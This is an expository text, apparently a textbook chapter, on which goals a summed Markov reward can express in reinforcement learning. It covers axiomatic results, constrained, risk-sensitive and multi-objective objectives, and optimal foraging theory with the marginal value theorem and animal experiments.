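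Suppose t is an hour's train ride, A is a concert and B is a quiet evening at home. If γ(t) = 1, the axiom requires a person to be indifferent between two coin flips. In the first, heads means the ride and then the concert, and tails means the quiet evening. In the second, heads means the ride and then the quiet evening, and tails means the concert. Both flips give her the same chance of the ride, the concert and the evening at home, and differ only in which of the other two follows the ride.

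Suppose that γ(t) is ½, the concert is worth 10, the evening at home is worth 4 and the ride is worth −1. The ride followed by the concert is worth −1 + 5 = 4, and the ride followed by the evening at home is worth −1 + 2 = 1. The ride halves the difference between the concert and the evening at home, from 6 to 3. The gambles in the axiom then have probabilities of ⅔ and ⅓, and both gambles are worth 4.

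Adding the same step before two futures can therefore shrink the difference between them, or eliminate it if γ(t) is 0, but it can't reverse their order. The factor must also be the same for every pair of futures. Someone who prefers concerts to quiet evenings breaks the axiom if the ride adds to her excitement before a concert but spoils an evening at home. The ride then widens the difference, which would require a γ(t) above 1.

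The theorem also implies that if the goal is a set of preferences that obey the axioms, the discount factor γ(t) is part of the task, because the preferences determine it as well as the rewards. One can find γ(t) by comparing the value of a step with the value of the same step taken twice, because u(tt) = r(t) + γ(t)r(t). If one step with a clean floor is worth 2 and two in a row are worth 3.8, then γ(t) = 3.8/2 − 1 = 0.9. This formula fails only for steps worth nothing on their own. Bowling and his co-authors use the formula in an algorithm that recovers all the rewards and discounts from preferences. For the vacuum robot's 16 combinations, the algorithm needs to compare only 32 histories of one or two steps, along with the empty one.

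The rewards have a fixed zero, unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, because adding a positive constant to every reward would favour longer histories, as in the grid world.

Comparing policies requires one more assumption, because a run may never end. Bowling and his co-authors rank one policy above another if, from some number of steps onward, it always gives the better lottery over histories. Without discounting, the vacuum robot that cleans at once stays five points ahead of the one that waits five steps, so it ranks higher even though the two have the same long-run average reward. If two policies keep overtaking each other forever, this rule ranks neither above the other.

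### From consumption streams to agents

The economist Tjalling Koopmans gave the first axioms for a discounted sum of utilities in 1960. One of them, stationarity, implies that if two streams share a beginning, changing that beginning does not affect which stream is better. Later economists built on his work, but most dealt with streams of consumption or income and assumed that outcomes were certain, as Pitis (2019) notes in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent in a random environment, however, chooses policies and cannot pick a stream directly.

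Pitis therefore starts from preferences over pairs of a starting state and a policy. He prefers these to bare histories because a history doesn't show how the agent would have coped with dangers that it risked but happened to escape. He assumes that preferences do not depend on the past, and adds three axioms to the usual four:

- Two policies are equally good if they differ only in situations that never arise.
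- The agent ranks its plans the same way just before and just after it takes an action.
- Following a policy for more and more steps before switching to another brings the utility ever closer to that of never switching.

These axioms let him derive a reward and a discount factor for each state and action. The factor can exceed 1 on some steps, as long as rewards are discounted in the long run.

A single fixed discount factor γ would not be enough to represent some preferences. In Pitis's example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths, and it can jump down to a lower path but not climb back. Staying on the high path is worth 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. With γ = 0.9, rewards that fit the best routes make the high path worth −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. The same reversal occurs for every fixed γ below 1.

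An MDP with a fixed discount can still reproduce the best policy and its utility. Pitis proves that the following reward does so for any γ below 1:

R(s, a) = U∗(s, a) − γE[U∗(s′)]

Here U∗ is the utility of acting optimally from then on. Such a reward works for an agent that finds the best policy, but it can mislead an agent that must choose between suboptimal options, as most learners must.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh simplify the argument by ranking lotteries over finite histories in an environment with Markov transitions. They add one axiom at a time to the usual four. Under memorylessness, a shared past doesn't affect how two futures compare, and the utility takes the form r(t) + m(t)u(A), where the multiplier m(t) is positive. A stronger axiom, additivity, sets every multiplier to 1 and gives the plain sum of rewards. A still stronger axiom applies when only the result matters, as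 in chess but not in gymnastics. The utility of a history is then a number assigned to its last state minus a number assigned to its first.

The fifth axiom of *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* generalises additivity and memorylessness. It is equivalent to additivity when γ(t) is always 1, and to memorylessness when γ(t) can be any positive number. The paper's framework also drops the requirement that the environment be Markov.

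### Whose preferences count

In Sutton's statement, the agent "receives" the reward, which could mean that the agent works it out from its own observations or that someone else supplies it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* calls the goals subjective in the first case and objective in the second. "Objective" here means that the preferences belong to a designer, who judges the run by what the designer observes. It does not mean impartial or correct. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) calls the designer Alice and the learning agent Bob.

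The theorem applies to both kinds of goal, but the histories are different for each. If the owner sees crumbs that the vacuum robot misses, two runs may look identical to the robot even though she prefers one. No reward computed from the robot's percepts can then represent her preference, but one computed from her observations can, if her preferences over those observations satisfy the axioms.

The designer's observations can also include a record of the past. If the owner keeps a note of whether the kitchen is done, her latest observation is enough to decide the reward for cleaning the bathroom. The reward is then Markov for her, though it would not be for a robot without the note.

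In this version of the theory, the designer supplies rewards that are already discounted, and the agent adds them up. With γ = 0.9, two clean squares earn the robot 2 on the first step but only about 0.70 on the eleventh.

Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have shown that human choices often break the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and his co-authors reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. The reply is fair, because a person can want something consistently and still choose badly, but it doesn't establish that people's considered goals obey the axioms. Abel and colleagues advise designers to ask whether a goal ought to fit all five axioms, because writing down a Markov reward makes it fit them. Goals that involve risk or strict constraints, for instance, can break the axioms.

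### Whether reward is enough for intelligence

In 2021, Sutton, David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup proposed in "Reward is Enough" that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. This claim concerns the abilities that come from pursuing a reward, whereas the reward hypothesis concerns which goals a reward can express. Either could be true without the other. Even if rewards cannot express some goals, pursuing a simple reward in a rich world might still require great intelligence.

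Silver and his co-authors illustrate the idea with an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn about tides, use tools, persuade people to help and build a company.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that maximising a single number could produce learning and imitation, but they argue that intelligence in general involves balancing several objectives and that an agent should receive a separate reward for each. Part of their evidence is that evolution, which selects for reproductive success alone, has produced animals with many drives that work on different timescales. Pain calls for an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. The brain also values food more as hunger grows, so there is no fixed exchange rate between food and other goods.

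This evidence shows that animals have several drives, but it doesn't rule out combining them into a single number. If the state includes hunger, the reward can depend on hunger, as it did for Singh, Lewis and Barto's simulated creature.

Vamplew and colleagues also make an argument about learning, which holds even if a single number can express every preference. Suppose a car's reward combines travel time and energy use, and its owner later decides to care more about energy. An agent that has learned about the two separately can adapt almost at once, but an agent that has seen only the combined number has no basis for adjusting. They add that separate objectives make it easier to explain a decision and to correct a bad trade-off.

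They also object to the pebble collector on safety grounds, because it resembles the superintelligent machine in a well-known thought experiment that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. They acknowledge that giving such a machine several objectives would not guarantee control over it. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, objects more broadly, tracing the emphasis on reward to behaviourism and to the economists' model of a self-interested human.

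### Rewards as a notation

All these disputes assume that a reward has a meaning, but we can't learn what anyone wants from a single reward of 7. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to the words of a language. They treat the rules for adding, discounting and averaging rewards as the grammar, and a preference ordering over policies as the meaning.

The preference depends as much on how the rewards are summed as on their values. At the fork in the earlier example, the same rewards favor the left branch under a plain sum and the right branch under a discounted sum with γ = 0.5.

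Different notations can also have the same meaning, just as "Rex chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by Rex" describe the same event. For instance, doubling every reward leaves the ordering of policies unchanged. But one version of a goal may be easier to use than another. In Abel and Ho's example, a person who wants to eat out less may find it easier to plan around cooking at home more, because she can start with a single dish instead of all the restaurants she could avoid.

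If a reward is meant to express the whole preference ordering, it can be wrong even when it makes the right policy best. The fixed-discount reward for the cliff leads a perfect optimiser to the right route but ranks the high and middle paths differently from the walker. Markov rewards are still attractive because they work with the Bellman equation, which makes good policies much easier to compute.

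## Goals that a single summed reward cannot express

The axioms describe in general terms which preferences a Markov reward can express, but a designer usually starts with a particular task and wants to know whether any reward matches it. Abel and colleagues studied this problem in 2021 for environments with finitely many states and actions. Their designer, Alice, states the task without rewards, by listing the policies she finds acceptable, ranking policies, or ranking runs of a fixed length. She then looks for a Markov reward that matches her list or ranking. If she listed acceptable policies, the reward must give all of them the highest possible expected return from the starting state, and every other policy a lower one.

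Abel and colleagues proved that, for each of these ways of stating a task, there is at least one environment with a task that no Markov reward can express. The theorem does not show how common such cases are.

### Sweeping one room and mopping the other

Suppose a robot moves back and forth forever between a kitchen and a bathroom, and in each room it either sweeps or mops. Its owner wants it to sweep one room and mop the other, but doesn't care which. The main example in "On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" has the same structure. It has two states and two actions, and a person named Alice accepts only the two policies that take different actions in the two states.

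Suppose some reward made both acceptable policies optimal. One policy sweeps the kitchen and the other mops it, so both actions must be optimal there. The same is true in the bathroom. Any policy that takes an optimal action in every state is itself optimal, so sweeping both rooms and mopping both rooms are also optimal, although the owner accepts neither.

Adding up the rewards leads to the same result. Let K be the reward in the kitchen and B the reward in the bathroom. For one visit to each room,

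[K(sweep) + B(mop)] + [K(mop) + B(sweep)] = [K(sweep) + B(sweep)] + [K(mop) + B(mop)]

The two acceptable policies have the same combined score as the two unacceptable ones, so they cannot each score higher than both unacceptable policies. Discounting multiplies every B by the same factor, so the combined scores stay equal. A summed reward cannot express the task "always move in the same direction" in a grid world for a similar reason. A policy that goes north in some squares and east in others is unacceptable, but it only mixes actions from acceptable policies.

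Alice can relax her demand and let the acceptable policies have different returns, as long as each beats every unacceptable one. This helps, for example, when the owner accepts any policy that mops at most one room. A reward of 1 for sweeping and 0 for mopping gives the three acceptable policies 2, 1 and 1 points per round, and mopping both rooms gives 0. If the three acceptable policies had to tie, mopping both rooms would tie with them. The relaxed demand does not help with the original task, because the equation above rules out any reward that puts both acceptable policies ahead.

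Abel and colleagues also describe a less troubling failure, in which Alice insists on a particular action in a state that the agent never reaches. No reward can express this preference, because it distinguishes between policies that behave identically in practice. It is reasonable to rule out such a preference, as Pitis's axioms do.

### What counts as a task

None of these failures arises if a task is just one policy that picks a definite action in each state, because some reward always makes that policy optimal (see the discussion of the reward hypothesis).

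Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that a reward can make every policy in a set optimal, and no others, if and only if the set can be described by listing the permitted actions in each state and accepting every policy that keeps to the lists. The owner's two policies together use both actions in both states, so the lists would admit all four policies. The condition also means that no reward can make random play the only optimal policy. If playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is optimal, so is always playing rock.

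Skalse and Abate nevertheless prefer to define a task as a ranking of all policies, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best one. This is a good reason to want a reward to specify more than a single optimal policy, but the more a reward must specify, the more tasks there will be that no reward can express.

### Testing a task with a linear program

If an environment is small and Alice knows it completely, she can compute whether any reward matches her task. The method of Abel and colleagues first calculates how often each policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. A policy's expected return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward, so each of Alice's demands is a linear equation or inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming, a standard technique, can then find rewards that give the acceptable policies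 equal returns and make those returns exceed the others by the largest margin. If that margin is zero, no reward matches the task.

Comparing every pair of policies would take too long, since three actions and 20 states give about 3.5 billion policies. The program therefore compares the acceptable policies only with their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. A policy has at most 40 neighbours in this example. These comparisons are enough because one can improve any policy one state at a time until it is optimal. An unacceptable policy improved this way must become a neighbour before it becomes acceptable, so a reward that ranks the acceptable policies above their neighbours ranks them above every unacceptable policy.

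Abel and colleagues used this test to estimate how often a task has no matching reward. For each setting, they drew 200 random tasks, each a set of acceptable policies, usually in environments with four states, three actions and γ = 0.95. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no matching reward. The share of tasks with a matching reward fell as the sets grew larger and as the policies in a set became less alike.

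So failures are not confined to a few contrived cases, at least in these small environments. But the experiment provides little evidence about how often real designers will run into them, because a person's acceptable policies usually share a purpose, which random sets lack. Abel and colleagues also caution that the trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

One experiment used a reward from the program in the grid world with the good and bad exits, with the chance of slipping raised to 35%. The acceptable policies were two that never risk slipping into the bad exit. A standard learning algorithm soon found one of them with the designed reward, but with the usual +1 and −1 it settled on slightly different behaviour. The comparison favoured the designed reward, because Alice had to know the right behaviour before she could compute it.

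### Memory, reward machines and temporal logic

The owner of the sweeping and mopping robot can get what she wants if the state includes what the robot did in the previous room and the robot earns 1 whenever it does something different. The best policy is then to alternate, sweeping one room and mopping the other. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling and his co-authors trace the original failure to their fifth axiom, which does not allow an earlier step to reverse a later preference. The owner's goal violates this axiom because what the robot did in the kitchen changes which action is better in the bathroom.

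Each remembered choice between two actions doubles the number of states, so the designer has to know which part of the past matters.

A reward machine records the part of the history that the reward depends on. It has a small number of internal states, moves between them when certain events happen, and gives rewards that depend on the move. For the goal of cleaning the kitchen and then the bathroom, it needs three states: "kitchen not done", "kitchen done" and "finished". The move to "finished" earns the reward. If the agent observes the machine's state along with the environment's state, the reward is Markov.

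In linear temporal logic, the designer describes the desired run instead of the rewards, using a formula built from events and words such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". Each run makes the formula true or false, and a policy's score is the probability that the formula is true. For example, "always eventually at the charger" requires a robot to keep returning to its charger forever. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) calls reward machines less expressive than temporal logic because they cannot state conditions on infinite runs.

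But a formula that is only true or false cannot express degrees of success. "Eventually clean" is equally true of a robot that cleans today and one that cleans next year. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating objectives by which rankings of policies each can produce. They proved that reward machines and linear temporal logic can each express tasks that the other cannot. This does not contradict the 2026 work, which compares the sets of runs each notation can describe.

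Long-run average reward can also express tasks that neither of these notations can. Subramani and colleagues conclude that none of the 17 formalisms is both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise with current methods. A designer could express any preference by ranking every policy directly, but she would have to do most of the agent's work herself.

### Constraints on an average

Many goals combine something to maximise with a limit that the agent must respect on average. A constrained MDP expresses such a goal with two rewards. The agent maximises the expected sum of r₁ while keeping the expected sum of r₂ above some threshold. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* includes an example in which an agent chooses L or R twice. Here, r₁ could be a courier robot's earnings, and r₂ could be its energy budget minus the energy it uses, which must not be negative on average.

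| History | Total r₁ | Total r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

Let A be an even chance of RL or RR, and let B be LL for certain. B breaks the limit and A does not, so the company prefers A. Now mix each of them equally with RR:

| Option | Expected r₁ | Expected r₂ | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 1 | −1 | No |
| Half A, half RR | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
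| Half B, half RR | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

The company now prefers the mixture with B, because both mixtures respect the limit and that one earns more. Mixing the same option into both choices has reversed its preference, which violates the independence axiom. So no utility function represents the company's preferences, and no summed reward does either.

If the energy limit is built into a single reward, r₁ + λr₂, no value of the weight λ makes the agent prefer the even mixture that the company wants. LL and RL are worth 1 − λ, and RR is worth λ. If λ is below 0.5, the agent always exceeds the limit. If λ is above 0.5, it always chooses RR and gets nothing from r₁. If λ is exactly 0.5, it is indifferent, so it has no reason to choose the mixture over the alternatives.

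The usual approach is to keep the two rewards separate and use an algorithm designed for constraints. The best policy may then have to choose actions at random, as it does here, and may depend on where runs are likely to start. An ordinary MDP always has a best policy that does neither.

Another objection is that the company's preference is irrational. When the even mixture comes out as LL, the robot uses too much energy, and the only justification is that it might have saved energy instead. This objection is persuasive for a single robot that could run out of power, but much weaker for a company with a thousand robots and a shared energy budget, because the savings of some robots offset the excess use of others.

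### Caution about risk

Skalse and Abate give the example of someone who prefers a sure reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble is worth 5.5 on average, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes it.

If this is the only choice in a run, the designer can make the agent cautious by shrinking large rewards. Rewarding the agent with the square root of each amount makes the sure option worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. This no longer works when rewards add up over time, because the square root of a sum is not the sum of the square roots.

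Suppose the designer cares about the expected square root of the agent's total reward, and the agent must choose between a sure 5 and an even chance of 11 or 0. An agent with a total of 0 should take the sure 5. An agent that already has 100 should gamble, because √105 is about 10.25, while √111 and √100 average about 10.27. The right choice therefore depends on past rewards, whereas an agent with an ordinary Markov reward always has a best policy that ignores them.

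Skalse and Abate prove a more general result for γ of at least 0.5. If two Markov rewards rank every conceivable run in the same order, one return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. Rescaling and shifting do not affect attitudes to risk, so a designer cannot add caution by rewriting the rewards while keeping the order of the runs. There can be exceptions if she considers only the runs possible in a particular environment. In a tree-shaped environment, for instance, only one route leads to each state, so the state already contains a record of the past.

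To supply this record in other environments, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add a number called stock to the state. It changes with each reward r:

new stock = (old stock + r)/γ

Suppose the designer wants a discounted return as close as possible to 5, and γ is 0.9. The stock starts at −5. After a reward of 2, it becomes (−5 + 2)/0.9, or about −3.33, so the agent needs a return of about 3.33 from that point on. Dividing by γ accounts for the smaller weight of later rewards.

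Without discounting, the stock is a running total. The designer can then return to an ordinary reward by giving the agent, at each step, the increase in the square root of that total. These rewards add up to the square root of the final total, as in the earlier construction from whole histories, but the agent has to remember only one number. Ávila Pires and colleagues also trained a neural-network agent to play the video game Pong and could make it aim for different final scores by changing its initial stock.

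This method makes the problem much larger, since the agent must learn what to do for every combination of state and stock. It also does not work for every objective. Ávila Pires and colleagues consider an agent that should maximise the probability of a discounted return above zero. At each step it can earn 1 and finish, or earn nothing and wait. The return is above zero however late the agent earns the 1, so waiting one more step always looks as good as finishing. A planner that counts on finishing later can therefore wait forever and earn nothing. Their guarantees for endless discounted tasks exclude objectives like this one, whose value jumps when the return changes only slightly.

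The cautious person is hard to dismiss as irrational, because maximising the expected square root of a total satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and breaks only the fifth. Some other forms of caution are easier to reject. Bowling and his co-authors describe an agent that receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the objective is the mean minus a large multiple of the variance, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that its total is always 1. An agent that received 1 therefore turns down a second 1 to make its total more predictable. An agent that remembers its first reward could do this, but a designer should first ask whether she wants it to.

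### Several objectives at once

Suppose an agent divides its time between two households, and a separate reward measures how much it helps each. Policy A gives them expected returns of 10 and 0, policy B gives them 0 and 10, and policy C gives them 4 and 4. A designer who judges each policy by the lower of its two expected returns prefers C.

A weighted sum with positive weights w₁ and w₂ cannot reproduce this choice. For C to beat both A and B, 4w₁ + 4w₂ would have to exceed both 10w₁ and 10w₂. Adding the two inequalities gives 8(w₁ + w₂) > 10(w₁ + w₂), which is impossible. Negative weights could make C win, but helping nobody would then score even higher.

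A more complicated reward would not solve the problem. Skalse and Abate prove that if any single Markov reward ranks policies in the same way as a rule for combining several returns, then a weighted sum of the separate rewards does too. This holds because every expected return is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state, so a return that depends only on the others must depend on them linearly. The theorem resembles a 1955 result by the economist John Harsanyi, who showed that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

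The theorem implies that, except in trivial cases, a designer cannot use one reward to rank policies by the lowest of their returns, by the number of targets they meet, or by one return subject to a minimum for another. This limit applies to the whole ranking, so in a known environment the designer can still make policy C optimal by rewarding its actions directly.

The alternative is to give the agent a vector of rewards and an algorithm that optimises the chosen rule for combining them. If the rule is smooth, the agent can improve its policy by small steps in the direction that raises the combined score. But many existing algorithms work for only one rule, and the best policy may depend on how much of each reward the agent has already collected. The designer still has to decide how to trade off the objectives.

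Judging by the worse-off household also violates the independence axiom, under which a mixture of two equally good options can be no better than either. A and B both score 0, but tossing a coin between them gives each household an expected return of 5, so the coin toss scores 5. Someone who values a fair chance will not find preferring the coin toss irrational. But one household still gets nothing after the toss, so a designer who wants both to receive help should not apply the rule to expected returns.

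### Safety before everything else

A designer may want an agent to put safety above any amount of other reward. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) formalizes this preference as an axiom called Safety First, under which a plan with any chance of an unsafe outcome is worse than every safe plan.

No finite penalty makes an agent refuse every gamble that risks an unsafe outcome. With a penalty of a million points, an agent will accept a one in two million risk to gain a single point, because the expected penalty is only half a point. A larger penalty only lowers the risk that the agent will accept. A preference for avoiding unsafe outcomes regardless of the gain violates the continuity axiom, because no gamble between a good safe outcome and an unsafe one is exactly as good as a mediocre safe outcome.

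Shakerinava and colleagues show that the other axioms lead to a reward with two parts. An unsafe outcome has utility (−1, 0), and a safe one has (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility. The agent compares expected values of the first number and uses the second only to break ties. In their example, an agent has four steps to move around a diagram in which some states carry a 10% chance of an unsafe outcome. It gives up a high reward to go in the safer direction, and goes for the reward only when both directions are equally safe.

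This approach keeps more of the standard theory than constraints do. Under a condition similar to a discount factor below 1, there is still a policy that doesn't choose at random, ignores the past and is best from every starting state.

The main drawback of giving safety strict priority is that ordinary reward matters only when two plans are exactly equally safe. Under this rule, a robot should stand still if every movement carries a tiny risk. When an agent has to estimate the risks, a small error can also break a tie and decide which plan it chooses. Strict priority is therefore suitable only if the designer would give up any amount of reward for any reduction in risk. Few people live that way, which gives some support to those who would reject the preference.

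Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a large penalty is often enough in a known environment. Suppose a safer plan always lowers the risk by at least 0.01 and lowers the other reward by at most 10 points. Any penalty above 1,000 then makes the agent choose the safer plan.

### Keeping a way back

An agent can follow the instruction "You should always be able to return to the start state" without ever going back. Skalse and Abate call such goals modal because they concern what the agent could do, not only what it does. Linear temporal logic cannot state them either, since its formulas describe only what happens in a run. A related system, computation tree logic, can describe the runs that were possible.

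If the designer knows the house, an ordinary reward is enough. She works out which places the robot could return from and penalises it for entering any other. But suppose the cellar door locks behind the robot in one house and stays open in another. Going through the door should be penalised in the first house but not in the second, although the state and action look the same. Skalse and Abate prove that every modal goal has a matching reward in each environment, but that no single reward matches it in every environment unless the goal does not really depend on what is possible.

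Abel and colleagues found a similar problem with a task that isn't modal. They describe two environments that swap the effects of two actions, so the action that keeps the agent in place in one moves it in the other. Alice wants the agent to take the same actions in both. A reward that depends only on the state can match her task in either environment alone, but no such reward can match it in both. She therefore needs to know which environment the agent will work in before she writes the reward.

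Skalse and Abate suggest letting the agent learn how easily it could return from each state, instead of working everything out in advance. The designer multiplies the reward for the agent's main task by a number that falls to zero when return is impossible. They outline an algorithm for this but leave building and testing it to later work. The agent has to learn an additional set of values, and it may have to take an irreversible step, such as going through a cellar door that locks behind it, to learn that it can't return.

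If being able to return matters only when someone may want the robot back, the designer could occasionally call the robot to the start and reward it for coming, which requires only an ordinary reward. She would have to decide how often to make these calls and how large a reward to give for each, and a large enough reward in the cellar would still lead the robot through the door.

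## Foraging as maximising a rate of reward

The search for food often fits a single summed reward quite well, though some other goals do not. In the 1960s and 1970s, biologists began to explain how animals feed by asking which behaviour would maximise some quantity, usually energy, an approach that became known as optimal foraging theory. Whereas a designer writes a reward for an agent to express a chosen goal, a biologist proposes a reward for an existing animal and checks whether the best policy under that reward resembles what the animal does.

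An optimal foraging model has three parts. The decision is the choice under study, such as which prey to eat or when to leave a bush. The currency is what the animal maximises in the model, usually energy gained per unit of time. The constraints are what the animal can't change, such as how long a shell takes to open or how much the animal can remember. In an MDP, the decision corresponds to the actions, the currency to the reward and how it is added up, and most of the constraints to the transition probabilities.

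*Optimal Foraging and Adaptational Hypotheses*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the example of crows that dig up clams on the shore but leave many of them uneaten. Opening a clam takes time that the crow could spend looking for a bigger one. Suppose a small clam holds 2 units of energy and takes a minute to open, while a large one holds 12 units and takes two minutes to find and one to open. The small clam yields 2 units a minute and the large one 4, so the crow should leave the small one. Richardson and Verbeek used a model of this kind to predict what share of clams of each size crows would eat, and the prediction was close to what they observed.

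Energy stands in for evolutionary fitness, roughly the number of descendants an animal leaves, which is much harder to measure over a morning's feeding.

### The marginal value theorem

The best-known result in the field is the marginal value theorem, which the ecologist Eric Charnov published in 1976. It concerns when to leave a patch, a place such as a berry bush where food becomes scarcer as the animal eats. According to *Grocery Shopping Under Simplified Marginal Value Theorem Predictions*, the theorem assumes that barren ground separates the patches, that eating depletes them, and that the forager knows how profitable they are.

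Let g(t) be the food gathered after t minutes in a patch, and T the travel time to the next one. Over a full round of travelling and feeding, the forager's rate of intake is

R(t) = g(t)/(t + T)

At the best t, a slightly longer stay neither raises nor lowers this rate, so its derivative is zero:

g′(t)(t + T) − g(t) = 0, which gives g′(t) = g(t)/(t + T)

The left side of the last equation is the rate at which the patch yields food at that moment. The right side is the average rate over the whole round, including travel. The forager should stay while the patch yields more than the average and leave when the two are equal.

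Suppose a bush yields g(t) = 6√t berries, so g′(t) = 3/√t. Setting this equal to 6√t/(t + T) gives t = T, which means the best stay is as long as the trip. The table gives the rate, in berries per minute, for four lengths of stay.

| Minutes at each bush | Rate if travel takes 4 minutes | Rate if travel takes 9 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 1.38 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 1.20 | 0.96 |

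When travel takes 4 minutes, the forager does best to stay for 4 minutes and gather 12 berries, a rate of 1.5 berries per minute. When travel takes 9 minutes, it should stay for 9 and gather 18, a rate of 1.0. The best stay exactly equals the travel time only because the gain curve is a square root, but with any curve that flattens out in this way, the forager should stay longer when travel takes longer.

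If patches differ in quality, the same threshold applies to all of them. A forager that averages 1.5 berries a minute and finds a rare bush yielding 12√t berries in t minutes should stay until the bush's rate of yield has also fallen to 1.5 berries a minute, which takes 16 minutes.

Effort can enter the calculation as energy spent. *Foraging as an evidence accumulation process* subtracts energy that the forager uses at the same rate whether it is feeding or travelling. This lowers both sides of the condition equally, so it doesn't change the best time to leave. If the rates differ, the best time changes. Gabay and Apps (2020), in *Foraging optimally in social neuroscience*, point out that a tiring journey makes it worth staying longer, whereas food that is hard to harvest makes it worth leaving sooner.

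### The average rate as the price of time

Charnov's forager maximises the long-run average reward, ρ. The Bellman equation for that objective subtracts ρ from the reward on every step. This subtraction accounts for the food the forager gives up with each minute it spends, which is the amount it could expect to gather in an average minute. Economists call this an opportunity cost.

When travel takes 4 minutes, we subtract 1.5 berries for each minute of travel and foraging. A 4-minute stay brings in 12 berries and takes 8 minutes including travel, so the deduction is also 12 and the net reward is zero. A 1-minute stay brings in 6 berries with a deduction of 7.5, and a 9-minute stay brings in 18 with a deduction of 19.5, so both have a net reward of −1.5 berries.

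The forager needs the average rate to decide when to leave, but that rate depends on when it leaves. Repeated guessing solves this problem. If the first guess is 1.0, the forager should stay 9 minutes, which yields a rate of 1.38. If the next guess is 1.38, it should stay about 4.7 minutes, which yields 1.495, and the next round is almost exactly right. Scholey, Apps and Humphries (2026) used this method in *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats* to find the best leaving times in their experiments.

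If the forager discounts later food by γ = 0.9 per minute, with the same bushes four minutes apart, the best stay rises from 4 minutes to about 5.4. Discounting makes leaving less attractive because the berries on the present bush are available at once, while those on the next are at least four minutes away. The longer stay lowers the average intake by only about 1%. However, *Should I stay or should I go?* derives the best policy for a forager with exponential discounting and finds that it may leave later or earlier than under Charnov's rule, depending on the discount rate and the environment.

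### Testing the theorem against simpler rules

Many species follow the theorem's broad predictions. In a 1982 field experiment, chipmunks filling their cheek pouches with sunflower seeds stayed longer and took bigger loads when the seeds were farther from their burrows, although the amounts did not match the model exactly. Gabay and Apps also list guinea pigs, squirrels, ladybirds, birds and people among the foragers that broadly conform. But an animal could show some of the same patterns by following a much simpler rule, such as leaving after a fixed time, a fixed number of finds, or a fixed time without a find.

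Webb, Steffan and colleagues (2025), in *Foraging animals use dynamic Bayesian updating to model meta-uncertainty in environment representations*, compared such rules with the theorem. Eight mice ran back and forth along a track between two ports that delivered drops of sugar water. The drops came less often the longer a mouse stayed, and a port refilled when the mouse went to the other one. The track was either 1 or 4 metres long, and there were four rates of depletion, with one combination of length and rate per day. The mice stayed longer when the track was long and when the ports ran down slowly, as the theorem predicts.

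The researchers then measured how far each rule's predictions were from the actual lengths of the visits.

| Rule for leaving | Root-mean-square error, in seconds |
|---|---|
| After a fixed time | 4.88 |
| After a fixed time without a drop | 5.86 |
| After a fixed number of drops | 6.57 |
| Marginal value theorem, true travel times and depletion rates | 4.90 |
| Marginal value theorem, values chosen to fit the mice | 4.10 |

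The fixed-number rule did worst because a given number of drops takes longer to collect at a port that runs down fast, whereas the mice left such ports sooner. The theorem with the true values did no better than a fixed time based on each mouse's own average. It did better only when the researchers assumed that the mice could have mistaken beliefs about the environment and chose the beliefs that best fitted their behaviour, which makes its advantage less impressive. Still, a fixed time cannot explain why the length of visits changed with the track and the rate of depletion.

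When Webb and colleagues made the timing of the drops more random, the best model combined the mouse's general expectations with its luck on the current visit. The model's error was 3.54 seconds, compared with 3.98 for the fitted version of the theorem. Other tasks may involve a simpler mechanism. *Reward-reset interval timing drives patch foraging decisions* describes another experiment, in which mice were rewarded with water, and attributes their decisions to leave to an internal timer that restarts with each reward.

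In *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils*, Güldener, Saravanakumar and colleagues (2024) gave 52 humans and 18 gerbils versions of the same problem. The humans searched for targets on a screen to earn money, and the gerbils poked their noses into spouts for food. The chance of a reward in a new patch was 50%, 75% or 100%, with no signal to show which, and it fell as the patch ran down. Both species stayed longer and collected more in the better patches, so neither was leaving after a fixed time or a fixed number of rewards.

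Güldener and colleagues also tested whether each find made the forager stay longer. Longer visits produce more finds even if the finds don't affect when the forager leaves, so the researchers compared the real visits with simulated ones in which finds had no effect. For people, each additional find was associated with about 2.1 extra seconds in the simulations and 3.4 to 3.7 in the real data. For gerbils, the real increase was smaller than the simulated one, so this test gave no sign that finds prolonged their visits. The behaviour of nearly all the gerbils fitted a rule of leaving after a certain time without food.

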